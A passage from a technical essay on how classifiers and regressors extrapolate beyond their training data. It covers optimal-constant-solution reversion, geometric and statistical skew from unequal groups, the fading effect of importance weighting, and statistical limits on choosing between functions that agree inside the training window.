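Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only when it has the same structure as the process that produced the data. That is too strong if a small error over a limited distance counts as generalization. *Into the danger zone* proves that polynomials and tanh networks, given enough examples, can extrapolate to any desired accuracy without having the exact formula. The training inputs come from a box with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and the guarantee holds wherever the queries fall in a larger box, with coordinates between −ω and ω.

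The condition is that the target function is holomorphic, which is a very strong form of smoothness: the function's values in one small area determine it everywhere else. Noise and finite data would normally make it hopeless to exploit this property far away. The theorem therefore requires more smoothness for a larger box, in proportion to

ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the error falls with more examples. If p is 1/2, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. The expression then equals 7 when the box is 25% wider than the training range and 197 when it is three times as wide. The nine examples span 3 units horizontally and 12 vertically, and a box with the same centre must be three times as wide to include q. By this measure, reaching q requires about 28 times as much smoothness as going 25% beyond the data.

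Extra coordinates can help extrapolation rather than hurt it. If the function is smoother in its later coordinates, extrapolation can go much farther along them, which *Into the danger zone* calls a "blessing of high dimensionality". However, the results are about quantities, and a label that jumps from A to B isn't smooth. The theorem could apply only to a smooth quantity underlying the labels, and we have only labels for the nine examples.

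### Unfamiliar images and the optimal constant solution

Classifiers of images and text often behave in the opposite way to the one that Hein and colleagues' theorem suggests. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to approach one fixed value as the inputs become more unlike the training data. That value is close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that minimises the average training loss when the input is ignored:

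OCS = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, and L(f, yᵢ) is the loss from predicting f when the label is yᵢ. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the OCS is the label frequencies in the training data. For the nine examples, it is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. So group balance, which does not affect the widest-margin line, determines the default prediction for unfamiliar inputs.

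Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on changed versions of the same tasks. For example, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object, and trained networks on product reviews by one group of people and tested them on reviews by others. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability that this classifier correctly assigns the test inputs to the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

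As the OOD score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the OCS, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. One of the losses made the network predict a range for a quantity, and this range became wider for unusual inputs. That counts against the simplest explanation, that all outputs shrink toward zero. The evidence from text is weaker than that from images. To make the change in reviews larger, Kang and colleagues kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is usually less confident about its mistakes anyway.

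Kang and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the signal shrinking as it passes through the network. Each layer's weights respond strongly only to the few patterns of activity that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so less of its signal reaches the next layer. If five successive layers each halve the signal relative to a familiar input, only about 3% is left. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. When the researchers set the signal to zero at a late layer and calculated the remaining layers' output, the result was close to the OCS.

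It is less clear why the constants should match the OCS. For a simplified network with two labels and one bias term at the end, they prove that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (coded +1 and −1) of the examples closest to the boundary. The bias reflects the overall label frequencies only if those examples have a similar mix of labels. In the nine-example case, six examples are at the minimum distance of 1 from the widest-margin line, three of each label, so the bias is zero and doesn't reflect A's majority.

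More recent theory supports parts of this account. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves that the internal features of OOD inputs shrink to zero late in training if the training method steadily pulls the weights toward zero. But the proof defines OOD inputs as those whose features are at right angles to the features of the training classes, which is close to assuming that the network doesn't respond to them.

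*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) finds a similar limit for tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples together with the query and predict its label without further training. If queries are so remote that the model weights every example nearly equally, they all get the same prediction, and accuracy is the share of those queries that have that label. A kernel smoother with power-law weights behaves similarly far from the data. The paper presents this limit as the end of a trend, not as a description of any particular experiment.

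### Large inputs and weak features

The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of being far from the data. Suppose a familiar image of a B contributes −6 to the difference between the outputs for A and B, and the bias terms contribute log 2 ≈ 0.69, reflecting a two-to-one majority of A's. The total is −5.3, so the network predicts B with 99.5% confidence. If scaling makes the image's contribution ten times as large, confidence in B rises to almost 100%. If the image is unfamiliar and its contribution shrinks to a tenth, the total is 0.09, and the network predicts A with 52% confidence.

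*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains why two-dimensional plots are a misleading guide to image classifiers. With only two coordinates, the obvious way to get far from the data is to magnify an input, which also magnifies a ReLU network's internal features. But images have limited pixel values, and an unfamiliar image differs mainly in its content. A deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes, and most other images contain these features only weakly or in unusual combinations.

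To test the filter, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on tiny black-and-white images of digits and then showed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but contained parts that looked like digits. But the filter is far from perfect. When they ranked ordinary test images and images from unrelated datasets by confidence, a test image ranked above an unrelated one about 88% of the time. They attributed more of the errors to unrelated images that produced the same internal features as training images than to extrapolation beyond those features.

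The exceptions to the OCS pattern also fit this explanation. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead the network. The altered images were more unusual by the OOD score, but they produced stronger features than the originals, and the outputs moved away from the OCS. Random specks, but not blurring, had the same effect on a network that estimates age from photographs. The network predicted higher ages for speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

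Limiting pixel values is not enough to prevent high confidence. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise images to the permitted range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them. On smoothed noise without scaling, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 83%, compared with 95% on real test images. That is closer to the OCS but still far from it, since the OCS would give each of the ten equally common classes 10%.

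When the classes are equally common, an output close to the OCS also doesn't determine the label. The label then depends on whatever weak signal remains, and the nearest category can still predict it better than chance, as in the NCG experiments. With six A's and three B's, a default of 0.69 in favour of A would outweigh a weak signal for B, but not a strong one.

A small ReLU network's label for q depends on the affine piece in which q falls, and the table for networks with two and three hidden units shows that this piece can favour either group. The considerations above don't make A the likely label, because two coordinates leave little content to filter and q is just the point (0.5, 2) multiplied by ten.

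### The OCS as a cautious default

The OCS depends on the loss function, so a designer can choose a loss for which the default is a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this with a task in which a correct label earns a reward of +1, a wrong label earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. They trained a network to predict the reward for each answer, rather than to name the class, and then chose the answer with the highest predicted reward.

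With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The OCS is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As an input becomes less familiar, the predicted rewards drift toward these values, and the network abstains. An ordinary classifier's predictions drift toward the label frequencies, which don't include abstaining.

On four image datasets, the two kinds of network earned similar rewards on familiar images. On increasingly unusual ones, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and earned more than the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. Kang and colleagues also calculated the rewards of an ideal policy that knew the reward rule and had access to the unusual images in advance. The reward-predicting network came much closer to those rewards than the ordinary classifier did.

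For the nine examples, always answering A earns an average reward of −0.67 and always answering B earns −2.33, so the default would again be to abstain. But that default depends on the balance between the groups. With these rewards, answering is better than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 80%. If nine tenths of the training examples were A's, always answering A would earn 0.5 on average, and a network that reverted to the OCS would label every unfamiliar input as A.

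## Unequal groups in the training of a classifier

Group size can change the label of a distant query, even though repeating an example doesn't move the widest-margin boundary. A large group is more likely to include an example near the boundary, which changes the widest-margin solution. Gradient descent also approaches that solution slowly, and until it gets there, the number of examples affects the boundary. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call the first effect geometric skew and the second statistical skew.

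Photographs of cows and camels illustrate the difference between reliable and unreliable features. Most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape is a reliable feature, while the background is unreliable because it matches the label only most of the time. A classifier that relies on the background will mislabel a cow in a desert, even if the shape alone is enough to identify it.

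### One reliable and one unreliable feature

Suppose twenty examples, each labeled A or B, lie at four points. The first coordinate is reliable because it is positive for every A and negative for every B. The second is usually negative for A and positive for B, but it is unreliable because these signs are reversed in the small groups.

| Label | Large group (nine examples) | Small group (one example) |
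|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The two features conflict at q = (5, 20), where the first indicates A and the second indicates B. The widest-margin line is x = 0, which does not depend on the unreliable feature and puts q in class A. The nearest example, (1, 1), is also an A, and a majority vote would tie at ten each.

Nagarajan and colleagues use a version of this example to show that the usual explanation for such failures is incomplete. The second coordinate agrees with the label 90% of the time, yet the widest-margin classifier gives it no weight.

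### Geometric skew

Real groups are more spread out than these. If a large group and a small group have the same range of values for the reliable feature, the large group is more likely to include an example close to the boundary. Suppose the closest examples in the large groups are still (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the closest in the small groups are (3, 1) and (−3, −1).

The widest-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every A an output of at least 1 and every B an output of at most −1. Its margin is 1 divided by the length of the weight vector. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature needs a weight of 1, so its margin is 1. Weights of 1/2 and −1/2 on the two features give an output of (x − y)/2, a weight vector of length 0.71 and a margin of 1.41. The widest-margin boundary is therefore the diagonal x = y. The output at q is (5 − 20)/2 = −7.5, so the label changes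 to B.

The unreliable feature reduces the total weight because it helps with the large groups, and the reliable feature needs little weight to overrule it in the small ones. To fit the small groups alone, the reliable feature would need a weight of only 1/3. Nagarajan and colleagues measure geometric skew by comparing two such lengths. Let s be the length of the smallest weight vector that fits the small groups using only reliable features, divided by the length needed to fit all the examples in the same way. When the unreliable feature takes the values 1 and −1, its weight u in the widest-margin classifier satisfies, apart from some correction terms,

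1 − 2√s ≤ u ≤ 1/s − 1

Here u is positive if the classifier follows the pattern in the large groups. If the small groups are nearly as hard to fit as the whole training set, s is close to 1 and u must be close to zero. If the small groups are very easy to fit, s is close to zero and u is at least about 1. Reversing the unreliable feature then lowers an output of 1 to −1, which changes the label. In the example, s is 1/3 and the theorem allows any u up to 2, so it does little to narrow down the actual value of 1/2.

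Even a small weight on the unreliable feature can matter for a distant query. The feature has size 1 in the training data but 20 at q, so a weight of 0.3 would contribute 6 to the output. The reliable feature, with a weight of 1, contributes 5, so the unreliable feature would change the label.

Nagarajan and colleagues checked whether larger datasets need larger weights by converting images of handwritten digits into 50,000 random features and separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The length of the widest-margin weight vector grew with the number of images. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult images, but don't prove it. They then added a two-valued feature that agreed with the label more often than not in training and always disagreed in testing. Test accuracy fell as the agreement in training grew stronger.

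Neural networks made similar mistakes. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs. The line colour matched the class in half the training images and was chosen at random from the other classes' colours in the rest. Accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when the test images lacked this correlation.

Another experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. About 20 of the 18,000 training images had a green tint and the rest had a blue one, with no link between tint and label. When every test image was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the failure to a less visible correlation of the label with part of the difference between the green and blue channels. A classifier can therefore make errors on a rare group even if that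 group's labels are as balanced as those of the other images.

### Statistical skew

In the original four-point example, the widest-margin line labels q as A, but a classifier trained by gradient descent may label it B for a long time. Let r be the weight on the reliable feature and u the weight on the unreliable one, so that the output is rx − uy. Both weights start at zero. The large groups contain a share p of the examples, and training minimises the exponential loss, which is e^(−m) for an example whose output is m on the correct side of zero. With infinitely small learning steps, the weights at time t satisfy

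r + u = ln(1 + 2pt)

r − u = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The output on the correct side is r + u for the large groups and r − u for the small groups. Both are positive as soon as training begins, so the classifier labels all 20 examples correctly from the start. But q gets the label A only when 5r exceeds 20u. The table shows how long that takes, along with the time for a query at (1, 20), where the reliable feature gives a weaker signal.

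| Share of examples in the large groups | Time until (5, 20) gets A | Time until (1, 20) gets A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Immediate | Immediate |
| 75% | 6 | 68,000 |
| 90% | 123 | 6 billion |
| 99% | 49,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

At a learning rate of 0.001, a time of 123 corresponds to 123,000 steps. The delay occurs because early updates follow the average of the examples, which includes the unreliable feature whenever the groups are unequal. As the outputs grow, the loss and its gradient become tiny. The unreliable weight u never decreases. With 90% of examples in the large groups, it rises toward 1.1, and its influence fades only because r keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of time.

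Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with more than one reliable feature, if the data have no geometric skew. The unreliable feature's share of the output shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t times a factor that is zero when the groups are equal and grows without limit as the large groups' share approaches 100%.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with an added feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition changes the number of examples without changing their positions, so it can't create geometric skew. On both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained on the unequal set did worse when the added feature's strength and its agreement with the label changed. Making the feature stronger than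 it ever was in training moves an image away from the data along the unreliable coordinate, much as q lies far out on its second coordinate.

Slow convergence also occurs on standard benchmarks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layer of image and text classifiers, which is a linear classifier on the features from earlier layers. After ten times the usual number of steps, the layer still had not reached the widest-margin solution.

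### When one label covers many clusters

So far, each label has had two groups. A label such as "vehicle" may cover many more, and a network can then learn to recognise each group separately or combine them. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied which of these happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all the points in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres all lie √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions.

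Once gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a low enough loss, the network approaches a solution to a margin problem like the one above, but over all the network's parameters. This solution may be only a stationary point, where small adjustments bring no first-order improvement. Frei and colleagues prove that every network at such a point accurately labels new examples from the clusters, however many hidden units it has. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples for k clusters in d dimensions, or about 850 for ten clusters in 10,000 dimensions. A set that large very likely includes examples from every cluster.

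The same networks are fragile. If both labels cover a fair share of the clusters, a change of size proportional to √(d/k) reverses the network's label for almost any example, while the clusters are about √d apart. The same direction of change works for all these examples, with its sign depending on the label. Frei and colleagues construct a more robust network, but training doesn't produce it when there are many clusters. It has one hidden unit per cluster, which switches on only when the input is more than halfway to that cluster's centre along the centre's direction.

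Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove what the fragile solution looks like when the centres are exactly at right angles and only the hidden layer learns. Every hidden unit that favours A learns nearly the same multiple of the average of all the A centres, and every unit that favours B learns the corresponding average for B. Apart from a positive constant, the network's output is

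f(x) = max(0, Σ μⱼ · x over A's clusters) − max(0, Σ μⱼ · x over B's clusters)

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j.

Suppose the data have 10,000 dimensions and form ten clusters, five for each label. The centres are 100 from the origin and 141 apart. Changing an input at an A centre by about 32 is enough to reverse the averaging network's label, because the change can lower the input's component along all five A centres and raise it along all five B centres. For a network with one unit per cluster, or a rule that uses the nearest centre, the change would have to be at least 71. With 100 clusters, a change of 10 would be enough to reverse the averaging network's label.

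Li and colleagues found that more detailed labels prevent the averaging. If the network is trained to predict which cluster an example comes from, each unit learns the centre of one cluster, and adding up the cluster probabilities for each label gives a robust classifier. Other networks can fit the cluster labels perfectly and still be fragile, but gradient descent doesn't find them in this setting.

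They also merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a small network on features from a pretrained network. With two labels, the small network's weights were about equally aligned with all five classes in a group, whereas with ten labels, most weights matched a single class. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, full networks trained from scratch with ten labels withstood adversarial changes on the two-label task better than those trained with two.

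### A query far from every cluster

Frei and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested small changes to familiar inputs, but not queries far from every cluster. We can still infer from their formulas what each solution would do with such queries. A theorem by Li and colleagues gives this inference some support for the averaging network. It shows that the trained network is close to the formula for every input at a distance of √d from the origin, whether or not the input is near a cluster. Farther out, the formula's output grows in proportion to distance, so the network's small bias terms should matter less.

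In the earlier example of ten clusters, we can describe a query by its component along each centre, where 1 means as far out as the centre itself. A query with a component of 3 along one B centre, 0.8 along each of the five A centres and zero along the rest is about 2.7 units from the nearest centre, almost twice the distance between two centres.

| Classifier | Label at the query | Label ten times farther out |
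|---|---|---|
| Nearest centre | B | B |
| Averaging network | A | A |
| One unit per cluster, outputs added | B | A |
| Network trained on cluster labels | B | B |

The averaging network's total is 4 for A and 3 for B, so several weak resemblances outweigh a strong one. In the network with one unit per cluster, units switch on only above 0.5, which initially removes most of each weak resemblance. Ten times farther out, this threshold hardly matters, and the network chooses A because its total is larger. The network trained on cluster labels uses the softmax function, which increasingly favours the largest component as the point moves farther out. This component corresponds to the nearest centre because all the centres are equally far from the origin.

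For a query at right angles to every centre, the first two networks in the table have an output of zero or close to it, so small errors in the weights determine the label. The network trained on cluster labels gives every cluster the same probability, so it chooses the label that more clusters have. If six clusters had the label A and four had B, it would choose A. Both theories assume that the clusters are equally common, so they don't cover the effect of unequal cluster sizes.

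### Why weights lose their effect

A common remedy for unequal groups is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that is larger for small groups. Another is resampling, which leaves out examples from large groups or repeats examples from small ones.

Reweighting can remove statistical skew. In the four-point example, giving each small-group example nine times as much weight makes the groups count equally. The unreliable weight u then stays at zero, and the classifier labels q as A as soon as training begins. The weights have to be set by group, because A and B already have ten examples each and giving each label equal weight would change nothing.

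Geometric skew is harder to remove. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it, which doesn't change the widest-margin classifier. In the version with the diagonal boundary, gradient descent eventually labels q as B whatever the weights are. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explain in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* why the effect of weights fades in networks that can separate their training data.

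The effect of a weight fades because of the shape of the loss. For an example with a large output m on the correct side, cross-entropy is close to e^(−m). Multiplying this by a weight w gives e^(−(m − ln w)), so the weight has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the output. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only about 5.5, which matters when outputs are around 5 but hardly at all when they reach 500.

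Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the weights affect how networks classify unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. They then ran the networks on ordinary test images, images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and random noise. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, that number was not clearly related to the weights for any of the three kinds of input.

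The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label to a test image, and 74% gave the same label to an image from the other eight classes. Models with the same weights but different random starts agreed slightly less often, at 78% and 71%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine starts. Almost every network labelled random noise as a cat. Mislabelling 5% of the training images didn't restore the effect of the weights, because the networks could still fit every image.

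When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images from the training set, the networks more often gave the more common label to test images, images from classes other than cats and dogs, and random noise. Weighting the loss to compensate didn't correct this.

Removing points can change the widest-margin line even though reweighting them can't. In the nine examples, counting each B twice would balance the labels but leave the line at x = 0, with q labelled A. We could instead balance them by keeping only three of A's six examples. There are 20 ways to do this, and q gets A in 11 of them and B in the other nine. The label depends mainly on whether we keep the example (1, 0). If we keep it, the line stays at x = 0, and if we remove it, the line usually tilts enough to put q on B's side. Balanced resampling can therefore make a distant query's label depend on which examples remain.

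### Ways to restore the effect

Stopping early preserves the effect of example weights, and training often stops early enough. People usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton found that its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle under the most extreme weights. A penalty on large network weights (L2 regularisation) also preserved some of the effect, because it keeps outputs from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, doesn't limit outputs in this way and didn't help. Byrd and Lipton point out that with a penalty, the effect of the example weights depends on an unrelated setting, which there is no obvious way to choose.

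Wang and colleagues changed the loss instead. If the loss on a well-fitted example is 1/m rather than e^(−m), weighting the example by w has the same effect as dividing its output by w. This effect doesn't become negligible as outputs grow, so the final boundary depends on the weights.

They analysed this loss for two clusters in very many dimensions, where the large cluster has τ times as many examples as the small one. The right weight for the small cluster is about τ³, or 1,000 when τ is 10. A cluster's influence is roughly its number of examples multiplied by their typical output. Training multiplies the output of each small-cluster example by the cube root of its weight, so a weight of τ³ makes up for having 1/τ as many examples. Under certain conditions on the distance between clusters, the error on balanced test data with this weight approaches zero as the sample grows, while the widest-margin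 classifier is wrong at least an eighth of the time. In experiments on images, classifiers trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy.

### Recent studies of reweighting

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) tracked the early training of a network on 100 images of each of two digits and 10 images of each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare ones by step 150, but separated the two rare digits only at step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In a simplified model, they show that the time needed to distinguish two classes is inversely proportional to the square root of their size. Weights based on the square root of class frequency remove the delay, but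 the final outputs are the same with or without them.

Weights can have a lasting effect if the model can't fit every example. This often happens when people keep a network's earlier layers and retrain only its last layer on new data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight that gives two labels equal error rates in this situation, assuming Gaussian groups and squared error. If the rarer label has a share π of the examples and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight is

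(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

The usual choice is the first term alone, the ratio of the two labels' frequencies. For a label with a 20% share, that ratio is 4. With five examples per feature, δ is 0.2 and the full formula gives 7. If δ reaches 0.4, no finite weight can equalise the error rates. Stromberg and colleagues also show that the best weight gives lower error than discarding examples of the common label, which leaves fewer examples per feature. Their experiments on photographs confirmed that smaller datasets need larger weights.

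Hill and colleagues asked why retraining the last layer often improves accuracy on the worst-classified group. Their evidence suggested that the improvement came from group balance, not from the new layer approaching a widest-margin solution that ignores unreliable features, as they had expected. In tests on birds against land or water backgrounds, photographs of faces, online comments and pairs of sentences, retraining generally helped only when the new examples were more balanced than the original ones. But on the sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the groups approached equal size.

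Reweighting can also move errors from one group to another. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) compared six kinds of classifier on populations in which the positive label was more common in one group than in the other. Reweighting generally made the classifiers miss fewer positives in the group where positives were rarer and more in the other group. For one decision tree, the difference between the groups' miss rates went from 0.3 percentage points to 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case, so these shifts would be hard to detect from accuracy alone.

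## Several rules that fit the same examples

The networks with two and three hidden units fit the nine examples equally well but disagree at q. The first has the straight boundary x = 0 and gives q the label A, while the second has a boundary that bends at a height of 12 and gives it B. More examples at heights of 10 or less wouldn't help a learner choose between these rules.

Real measurements contain noise, and two candidate rules may agree only approximately on the training data. More examples then make the rules easier to tell apart, but the number needed can be enormous. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for that number.

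### A limit on every test

Suppose one of two known functions, P₁ or P₂, produced the training data, and we want to find out which. All the training inputs lie in a limited range, called the training window. Each of the n examples gives the function's value at a random input, plus noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The typical gap between the two functions in the window is ε, the square root of their average squared difference. A test is any procedure that examines the data and names one of the functions. However clever the test, its chance of being right is, for at least one of the two functions, no more than

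Φ(√n · ε / (2σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. If ε is zero, the limit is Φ(0), or 50%, which is no better than chance.

The formula comes from treating the n measured values as a single point in n dimensions. Without noise, this point would be at one of two places, one for each function, typically √n · ε apart. The best test picks the closer place, so it fails when noise moves the point more than halfway toward the wrong one, a distance of √n · ε/2. Since the noise in any direction has standard deviation σ, the test succeeds with probability Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)).

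With 200 examples, noise of 0.5 and a gap of 0.071, the limit is Φ(1.00), or 84%. Raising it to 99% takes about 1,070 examples. If the gap is 0.0016 instead, the limit with 200 examples is 50.9%, and raising it to 99% takes more than two million examples.

The limit also applies to cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the training data and checks it on the rest, because all of those data come from the window. The formula doesn't depend on how much the two candidates disagree outside the window. Assuming that the true function is smooth doesn't help either, since both candidates may be smooth.

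### A sine wave and a polynomial

The gap of 0.0016 comes from a real pair of functions. One is sin x, and the other is its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

The two curves look almost identical on a graph from −π to π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with tanh units on 128 noise-free values of sin x, with x between −π and π, then tested it on x between π and 3π. They trained an otherwise identical network on the same values but replaced the input x with two numbers, sin x and cos x, known as Fourier features. The errors in the table are average absolute errors divided by the average size of the true values, so a model that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

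| Input to the network | Error inside the window | Error outside, if the sine is true | Error outside, if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

The two networks fit the training window equally well, but only the one with Fourier features continued the sine beyond it. If the true function were the polynomial, that network would do hardly better than always predicting zero.

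Sparse regression, which builds a formula from as few terms as possible, can use Fourier features to fit the polynomial closely inside the training window and still fail to continue it outside. When Aguilar and colleagues tried this, the normalised squared error was 0.000003 inside the window and 0.998 outside it. With powers of x as features, sparse regression continued the polynomial almost perfectly, but its error on the sine exceeded 9,999%.

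This comparison favours the Fourier features, because one of them is the correct answer and the network only has to copy it. The experiment also does not test the limit above. Without noise, a good enough test could distinguish the two functions, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. The network with the raw input failed because of how it continues a curve, not because the data lacked the information.

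A model can also acquire a preference from earlier training. TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of the polynomial instead, its forecast still followed the sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

### Features determine which points are near

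Whether a point is far from the training data depends on the feature map, the function that converts an input into the numbers a learner uses. On the original number line, the nearest training input to x = 2.5π is π, which is 4.7 away and has a sine of 0. If the feature map instead converts x to sin x and cos x, the coordinates of a point on a circle, then 2.5π lands on the same point as the training input 0.5π, whose sine is 1, the correct answer.

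The same can happen to q. Suppose the second coordinate is a time of day, in hours after midnight. Then −2 is 10 p.m., and q's value of 20 is 8 p.m., two hours earlier. If we measure hours around the clock, q is 3.6 units from (2, −2) and 7.2 from the closest example of B, so the nearest-neighbour rule changes q's label from B to A. No two of the nine examples are more than 12 hours apart, so the distances among them stay the same, and we can't tell from the training set which measure to use.

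Other feature maps leave the query outside the training range but make the pattern easier to continue. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line, as does taking the logarithm of the output alone for 4^(x−1). Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines to 150 noisy examples with x between 1 and 2, then tested the lines at values of x up to 10.

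| True source of the data | Logarithms taken | Error measured against x² | Error measured against 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Input and output | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | Output only | Over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| 4^(x−1) | Input and output | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | Output only | Over 9,999% | 12.8% |

The choice of features determines how the learner extrapolates, and the source of the data makes little difference. With logarithms of both the input and the output, the learner predicts something close to x² even when the data come from the exponential, and with the logarithm of the output only, it predicts something close to the exponential even when the data come from x².

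Good features help only if the model can use them. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line, but a neural network trained on these logarithms still had an error of 83% because it didn't continue the line. The logarithms of the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and those of the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30, so the network still had to extrapolate.

Aguilar and colleagues also tested the idea on classification, using microscope images of lymph nodes. They trained a network to recognise tumours in images from three hospitals, then tested it on images from another hospital whose slides were stained differently. Given one tumour image and one normal image from the new hospital, the network scored the tumour image higher 75% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the training hospitals. Converting every image to a common staining raised the new hospital's figure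 to 98%, while applying one arbitrary colour change to all images lowered it to 63%. The conversion also reduced the distance between the new hospital's typical colours and the training colours from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations.

How well features fit inside the window is a poor guide to whether they are the right ones. In a test on periodic functions of two coordinates, Fourier features with a frequency 10% too low had an error of 0.004 inside the window, slightly better than the 0.008 for the correct features. Outside the window, the error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and still 0.008 with the correct one. In a test with four interacting coordinates, correct features for only one, two or three of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, worse than the 0.35 for the raw coordinates.

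### Examples from just beyond the window

Two functions that nearly agree inside the window may separate quickly outside it, so a few examples from outside can distinguish them better than many from inside. If the gap between the functions grows from zero at the window's edge at a constant rate r, the typical gap over a strip of width w just outside is rw/√3. This equals the gap inside the window, ε, when w = √3 · ε/r. An example from a wider strip is more informative than one from the window.

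To test this, Aguilar and colleagues generated 200 noisy values of the sine between −π and 0 and fitted them with four sets of features: Fourier features, powers of x up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, and x alone. Cross-validation within that interval chose the Fourier features in 244 of 300 trials (81%) and one of the polynomials in the other 56. When they instead selected the model that best predicted 100 more values between 0 and π, they chose the Fourier model in all 300 trials.

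That strip was as wide as the window, and the extra values gave this method 50% more examples. Narrower strips were less reliable. With a strip 5% as wide as the window, the choice was right 77% of the time with 10 examples and 90% with 100. At 20% of the window's width, it was right about 99% of the time. The formula √3 · ε/r gives a minimum width of about 0.5%, but in a strip of roughly that width the choice was right only 57% to 69% of the time, worse than cross-validation. The formula ensures a gap between the functions, but a small, noisy sample may not reveal it.

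Collecting a tenth labeled example, at (1, 14), would distinguish between the two rules given at the start of this section. The straight boundary puts that point in class A, and the boundary that bends at 12 puts it in class B. But the new label wouldn't rule out a boundary that bends at 15, which also puts q in class B.

### Two operations with the same training set

The networks above differed in their inputs, but networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also generalize differently from the same training data. The clearest evidence comes from networks trained on mathematical groups, which are unrelated to groups of examples. A mathematical group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, following a few fixed laws. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025)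 examined the internal workings of small networks that had learned such operations. In a separate experiment, Wilson Wu and Louis Jaburi trained networks on pairs of elements for which two different operations give the same result.

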